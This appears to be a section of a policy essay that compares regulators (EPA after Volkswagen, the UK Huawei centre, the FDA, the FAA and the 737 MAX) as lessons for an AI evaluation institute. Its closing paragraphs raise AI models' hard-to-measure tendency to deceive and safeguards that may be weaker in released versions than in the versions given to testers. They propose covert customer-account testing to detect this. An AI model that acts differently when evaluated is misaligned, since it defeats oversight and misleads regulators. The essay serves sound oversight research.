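### Which factor tracks success

The EPA appears twice in the table because it changed its methods after the Volkswagen scandal.

| Case | Legal power | Depth of access | Independent measurement | In-house building | Outcome |
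|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, before the scandal | Strong | Cars, company data and disclosures | Standard tests only | None | Missed Volkswagen's fraud for years |
| EPA, since 2015 | Strong | Much the same | Varied tests, including on the road | None | Found defeat devices at another company |
| Britain and Huawei | Weak, mostly by agreement | Source code and equipment | Extensive | None by the evaluators | Found hundreds of flaws, but Huawei fixed few of the causes |
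| FDA | Strong before approval, weaker afterwards until 2007 | Data on individual patients | Re-analysis and inspections, few trials of its own | None | Kept out thalidomide, acted slowly on Vioxx |
| FAA and the 737 MAX | Strong | Wide in principle, poor for MCAS | Little on MCAS | None | Certified an aircraft with a fatal flaw |

Success is most closely associated with independent measurement, if re-analysing a company's raw data counts as independent measurement. The two EPA rows are the strongest evidence for this. The agency had the same basic powers before and after 2015 and built no cars in either period. It missed Volkswagen's software while it relied on the standard tests, but after it began varying them, the tests helped it find defeat devices at another company. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the EPA had caught other defeat devices in earlier decades, and the scandal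 made it more suspicious and better informed about what to look for.

The EPA and the FAA both had ample legal power when they failed, so legal power doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. It mattered more after someone had found a problem. The EPA could stop Volkswagen's sales, while the British evaluators kept reporting the same kinds of flaws to a company that didn't improve. Deep access helped the British evaluators mainly by letting them explain exactly why they couldn't give a stronger assurance.

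The table shows that regulators have found serious problems without building the products themselves. It can't show whether building them would have helped, because none of these regulators did so. An FAA engineer who had designed flight controls might have seen what was wrong with MCAS sooner, but would still have needed to know how the system worked.

Four cases can't support much more than this. All are famous, most of them because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how well regulators usually do. In the five years before the 737 MAX review, for example, the world averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and the reviewers credited this partly to the FAA's certification process. The labels in the table are also debatable. The Huawei centre could be called a failure if its job was to make the equipment secure, but a success if it was to tell the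 government the truth.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Regulators of cars and drugs usually know what they are measuring. The EPA can measure nitrogen oxides in grams per kilometre, and the FDA can count heart attacks. There is no agreed unit for an AI model's tendency to deceive people, and no agreed limit on how much is acceptable. Even if an institute measured such behaviour carefully, a developer could reply that the test doesn't represent anything important.

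Drugs and cars also stay much the same after approval. A pill will contain the same molecule next year, so a trial remains relevant for as long as people take the drug. Kalkar and colleagues argue for reassessing an AI system after each update. Developers release new models every few months, so an institute would have to repeat much of its work more often than any drug regulator does.

The Huawei case is closer to AI. The company's software kept changing, some serious flaws survived from one version to the next, and the oversight board had to state its conclusion as a judgement instead of a number. MCAS also changed during certification, and the FAA lost track of the changes. These cases suggest that an institute should put a good deal of effort into finding out what has changed since its last test.

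The lesson from Volkswagen applies best where success is easy to score, as in hacking tests and attempts to get past safeguards. The West Virginia researchers needed no permission from Volkswagen to drive its cars on public roads. An institute could similarly open ordinary customer accounts and test a released model without telling the developer. It could then compare the results with those from the version it received for official testing, to see whether the safeguards were equally strong. The developer might detect and close the accounts, which would itself be useful to know. This method would not work for unreleased models, including those used only internally, so the institute would still have to ask the developer for access to them.
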